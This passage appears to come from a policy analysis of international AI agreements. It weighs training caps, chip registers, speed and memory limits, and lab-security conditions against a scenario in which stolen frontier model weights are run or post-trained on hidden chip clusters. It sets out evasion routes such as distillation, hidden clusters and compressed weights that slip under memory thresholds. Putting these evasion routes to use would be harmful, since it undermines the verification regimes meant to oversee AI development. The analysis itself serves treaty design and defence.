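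| Aguirre's caps on total and speed | Run the model on all three clusters, and add up to $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP | A missing report, if someone finds the cluster | Little at first |
| Combination | Run the model on 16 chips | As with the register, plus new chips that go missing | Secrecy, better models and growth in computing |

### Training caps and how to count post-training

If the agreement limits only new training runs, the thief and the owner may both post-train the model as much as they like. The owner can probably do so on far more chips, so it need not fall behind because of the theft. But the agreement no longer keeps capabilities from rising, because developers can improve old models instead of training new ones.

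Counting post-training toward the cap closes this gap, but it also stops the owner from responding to the theft by improving the original model. The owner and the thief each get an allowance of $10^{23}$ FLOP, or 0.02% of the compute used to train the original. Ten thousand hidden chips would use that up in three hours and could then keep training illegally. To prove the breach, inspectors would have to find the building that housed the chips and show what they had been used for.

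Drafters also have to decide how to count training compute. MIRI's draft counts post-training separately from earlier training, while Aguirre adds it to the model's previous total. He would count every computation that could have affected an output, back to the point where a person made a significant change. A small model trained with $10^{23}$ FLOP on the stolen model's answers would then count as slightly more than $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Under this method, a thief could not get around the limit by distilling the model or by splitting post-training into several short runs. However, a model file does not contain this history, so inspectors would need records that a thief is unlikely to hand over.

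The result also depends on the level of the cap. Under Aguirre's limit of $10^{27}$ FLOP, the thief could lawfully double the training that went into the stolen model, which would take the 10,000 chips 585 days. If a cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP counted training the same way, the model would already be at 500 times the cap, and neither the thief nor the owner could lawfully fine-tune it.

### Registers and speed caps

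With a register, inspectors no longer have to prove what a large hidden cluster did, because having an unregistered cluster of that size is itself a violation. This helps against the thieves with 1,000 and 10,000 chips but not against the one with 16, whose chips don't need to be registered.

Monitoring can also stop the thief from running the stolen model on its registered chips, if the rules on use are strict enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes an allow list, under which an international authority certifies particular jobs, such as running a named model on a named type of server. The chips would run only code the authority had issued. The thief could then run the stolen model only on hidden hardware. However, honest companies would also need approval for their own models.

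Such checks may not be ready when governments need them. *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. If states began an agreement sooner, they would have to rely more on counting chips, stationing inspectors and turning off hardware they could not check.

A speed cap could address theft because it restricts running a model, but Aguirre's cap of $10^{20}$ FLOP per second is far too high for this purpose. He equates $10^{18}$ FLOP per second with about 1,000 H100s, so his cap corresponds to about 100,000. The largest hidden cluster would run at a tenth of that speed. He chose the numbers to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, not to address theft, and in March 2025 no developer had trained a model as large as his cap would allow.

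His reporting rule covers more, because operators would have to report any model above $10^{25}$ FLOP or any that runs faster than $10^{18}$ FLOP per second. The stolen model exceeds the first threshold wherever it runs, so even the thief with 16 chips would have to report it. That thief would break the rule and very likely not be caught.

Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds in other proposals. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and others, 2025) has the same training limit as Aguirre but a speed cap ten times lower. The combined speed of the 10,000 hidden H100s would still be about one per cent below that cap. But the proposal also requires a licence for clusters of $10^{17}$ FLOP per second or more, about 100 H100s, so the clusters of 1,000 and 10,000 would both need one.

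Inspectors could also slow down registered chips. *Article VII* of the draft treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would let the inspecting authority restrict how fast these chips calculate and read their memory. This could make a registered data centre much less useful to a thief, but it would have no effect on chips the authority does not know about.

### The case for limiting chips

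A cap on chip stocks applies whether or not a model's weights were stolen. It limits how many copies a thief can run and how quickly the thief can train, and inspectors can check it without learning what the chips are used for.

A cap on total chip stock also helps against a thief who stops hiding. A party with a million registered H100s could expel the inspectors and add $10^{25}$ FLOP to the stolen model in less than three hours. With a total stock of 10,000, it would need 12 days. Monitoring lets the other parties see this happening but doesn't slow it down.

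Parties can comply with a chip cap by turning some chips off instead of destroying them. Koopmanschap and Barten consider complete shutdown reliable even if other monitoring fails, since an operator can cut power to a whole facility from one point. Inspectors from a rival state can confirm that the chips have no power. But a government can expel the inspectors and turn the power back on.

Yearly chip production is easier to limit than existing stocks because few companies make the chips. If inspectors track every new chip, they need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. But only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a production cap, while seven include a register of chip locations.

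A production cap eventually limits the stock too. If the world makes $P$ chips a year and each lasts $L$ years, the stock settles at

$$N = P \times L$$

If two million H100-equivalents are made each year and each lasts four years, the stock would settle at eight million, about a fifth of the likely stock at the end of 2026. But the existing chips would take years to wear out, and the thief with 10,000 chips needs only 12 days. A thief who cannot buy replacements may also keep using chips that a company would have retired.

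If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI* is more cautious about exporting chip factories than chips because, according to its commentary, chips typically last only a few years, while a factory can keep producing them. A particular concern is a state that joins the agreement, builds up a chip industry and then withdraws. If that state had also stolen a model, it would have the weights from the start and could use its membership to acquire the hardware.

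### The case for limiting training

The strongest argument against relying on a chip-stock cap is how low it would have to be. To keep the thief from adding $10^{25}$ FLOP within a year, the cap would need to be about 320 H100s, including both declared and hidden chips. Chinese companies use an estimated 2.8 million H100-equivalents, so China would have to give up 99.99% of them. The United States would lose even more, along with nearly all its commercial AI services. A cap of 16,000 H100s would impose a one-year delay on a violator who starts from scratch, but it is hardly more realistic.

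Scher and colleagues point out that the US government can take private property for public purposes if it pays compensation. Buying out the owners of ten million H100-equivalents would cost roughly $310 billion at the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100.

A low cap also makes hidden chips more valuable. Hiding 10,000 chips adds 0.1% to a cheater's computing power if each side may hold ten million, but doubles it if each side may hold only 10,000. Nuclear disarmament has a similar problem, since ten secret warheads matter much more once all the others have been scrapped.

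A training cap affects far fewer people. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), another MIRI paper, estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Inspectors can therefore focus on a small number of large sites, and everyone else can keep using existing models.

Both kinds of cap weaken as algorithms improve. If the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a cap of 320 chips would have to fall to about 107 after one year to remain as strict. Governments can lower a training cap by changing a number in the agreement, though smaller training runs are harder to find. Lowering a chip cap also requires them to take away more chips.

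A training cap with a register is therefore the better basis for an agreement. A chip-stock cap low enough to restrain the thief by itself would put most of the AI industry out of business. A looser cap would still be useful against a party that expels the inspectors, and a production cap would keep hidden clusters from growing. None of these caps would stop the thief with 16 chips from using the model to break into computer networks.

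### Counting memory as well as speed

MIRI's revised limit for unregistered clusters, 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, still lets the thief keep 16 H100s. The table shows the effect of halving that limit, again assuming about 10 gigabytes per agent.

| Version of the model | Size of the weights | Agents with 1,280 GB | Agents with 640 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits per weight | 1,050 GB | 23 | 0 |
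| 4 bits per weight | 610 GB | 67 | 3 |
| Heavily compressed | 300 GB | 98 | 34 |

Halving the limit would force the thief to choose between three agents and a heavily compressed model that might work much less well. It would also bring more universities and small companies under inspection, because one ordinary server with eight H100s would reach the new limit.

No practical memory limit would completely prevent the thief from running the model, because excluding the 300-gigabyte version would require inspectors to register individual Apple desktop computers. Barnett suggests limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and giving them cloud access instead. This would make small clusters harder to assemble, and inspectors would not have to visit every small office, but it would not affect chips the thief already owns.

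### Stopping before models are dangerous to run

The thief gets a much less useful model if governments set the limit early enough. If the best existing model had taken $10^{24}$ FLOP instead of $5 \times 10^{26}$, and nobody could do serious harm just by running it, the thief with 16 chips would pose little danger. The thief with 10,000 would have a head start of 0.2%, so the other parties would have almost the full 585 days to find the cluster. An early limit is the only repair considered here that helps against all three thieves even after the theft.

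Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model shows how early that might be. It includes models that cannot cause a catastrophe themselves but could substantially help to develop one that can, and models that somebody could modify to do either. Barnett classifies developing such a model as almost impossible to reverse, but considers untracked chips difficult to bring back under control and a government's refusal of inspections reversible. This is a good reason to restrict training first, even if the arrangements for counting chips are incomplete.

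It is hard to know where to set a training limit. Barnett concludes that governments should act before the evidence is clear. Doing so would mean giving up medical, scientific and commercial benefits to prevent a danger that might have appeared only much later, or not at all. The proposed limits differ by a factor of 1,000. Scher and colleagues would cap training at $10^{24}$ FLOP, a 2025 proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues at $10^{25}$, and Aguirre at $10^{27}$.

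It may already be too late to prevent some dangers, including cyberattacks, by limiting training. A thief who copied GPT-6.2 Astra could probably use it to attack poorly defended organisations without training it further. Automated AI research is less advanced, since people at Anthropic still supervise the work. An agreement reached soon might therefore still prevent the development of models that can do this research without supervision.

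### Laboratory security as a condition of entry

Governments could require each state to protect its developers' best models before it joins a treaty. Neither Miotti's treaty nor MIRI's draft requires this. Aguirre's scheme for national regulation comes closer. Developers of the most capable permitted systems would need an approved safety and security plan before training and would have to demonstrate their cybersecurity before release. Regulators would assume that even closed models will spread unless there is very high assurance that they are secure.

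Inspectors would have to check more than the finished model file. Barnett points out that ordinary training already puts many copies of a model on different chips and saves many intermediate versions. A laboratory that guards the finished file well could still lose a copy from the training cluster.

A strict entry condition might exclude the states that most need to join. Reaching RAND's SL5 could take years, and in the meantime developers could keep training better models and thieves could keep stealing them. A rival's inspectors would also learn how each laboratory protects its weights, which would help a thief.

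It would be better to let states join at once and make permission to run their most capable models depend on security. A laboratory that failed an inspection would have to take the model offline until it had fixed the problem. Companies would then have a strong commercial reason to improve security, and the limits on training would not be delayed. This rule would make later thefts less likely, but it would do nothing about a copy stolen on the first day.

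### Whether the victim would stay

A party that suspects a theft may consider leaving the agreement to train freely again. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to weigh the risk that a covert project will succeed against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. *Verification for International AI Governance* compares states without verification to players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would gain from cooperating but neither can rely on the other to do so.

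Leaving the agreement would not recover the stolen copy, so it makes sense only if the thief might otherwise get ahead by improving the model, and 16 chips are too few for that. A victim that suspects a cluster this small would do better to repair its networks and threaten retaliation, because leaving would also let its rival train on all its registered chips.

With larger clusters, the decision depends on whether a search can reduce the suspicion. Suppose the victim thinks there is a chance $p$ that its rival is post-training the model on a hidden cluster, and a search would find that cluster with probability $d$. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to

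$$p' = \frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

Suppose the victim of the theft sees a 40% chance that a hidden cluster exists, and will leave the agreement if that chance is still above 30% after a search finds nothing. If the search had a 90% chance of finding a cluster of 10,000 chips, the victim's estimate falls to 6% and it stays. If the search had a 50% chance of finding a cluster of 1,000 chips, the estimate falls to 25% and the victim still stays. If that chance was only 30%, the estimate falls to 32% and the victim leaves. A cluster of about 1,000 chips may be the greatest threat to the agreement, because it is large enough to improve the stolen model within months and small enough to escape a search. A cluster of 10,000 chips is easier to find, but it might finish improving the model before the search ends.

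The victim would be most likely to leave an agreement that counted post-training but had no register, because it could neither improve its own model nor check what its rival was doing. A cap on new training alone would give it less reason to leave, since it could respond by post-training the original model, but would also protect it less. Aguirre's caps would let it add another $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. With a register, or the full combination, it could at least demand a search.

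Large stocks of registered chips also make it easier for the victim of a theft to wait for better evidence before leaving the agreement. A victim with a million H100s could match $10^{25}$ FLOP of hidden post-training in less than three hours once its code and data were ready. If a strict cap left it with only 1,000, it would need 117 days and might leave on weak evidence rather than risk falling behind. But large stocks would also let the thief break out openly, so the parties have to decide which danger worries them more.

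The MIRI draft takes this reserve away from a party that leaves lawfully. If the victim stays and asks to raise the training limits instead, a suspected thief on the Executive Council could veto the request. Drafters could let a victim with strong evidence match the rival's suspected post-training, under inspection and without the rival's consent. They would have to set a high standard of proof, or any party that wanted to resume training could do so by accusing another of theft.
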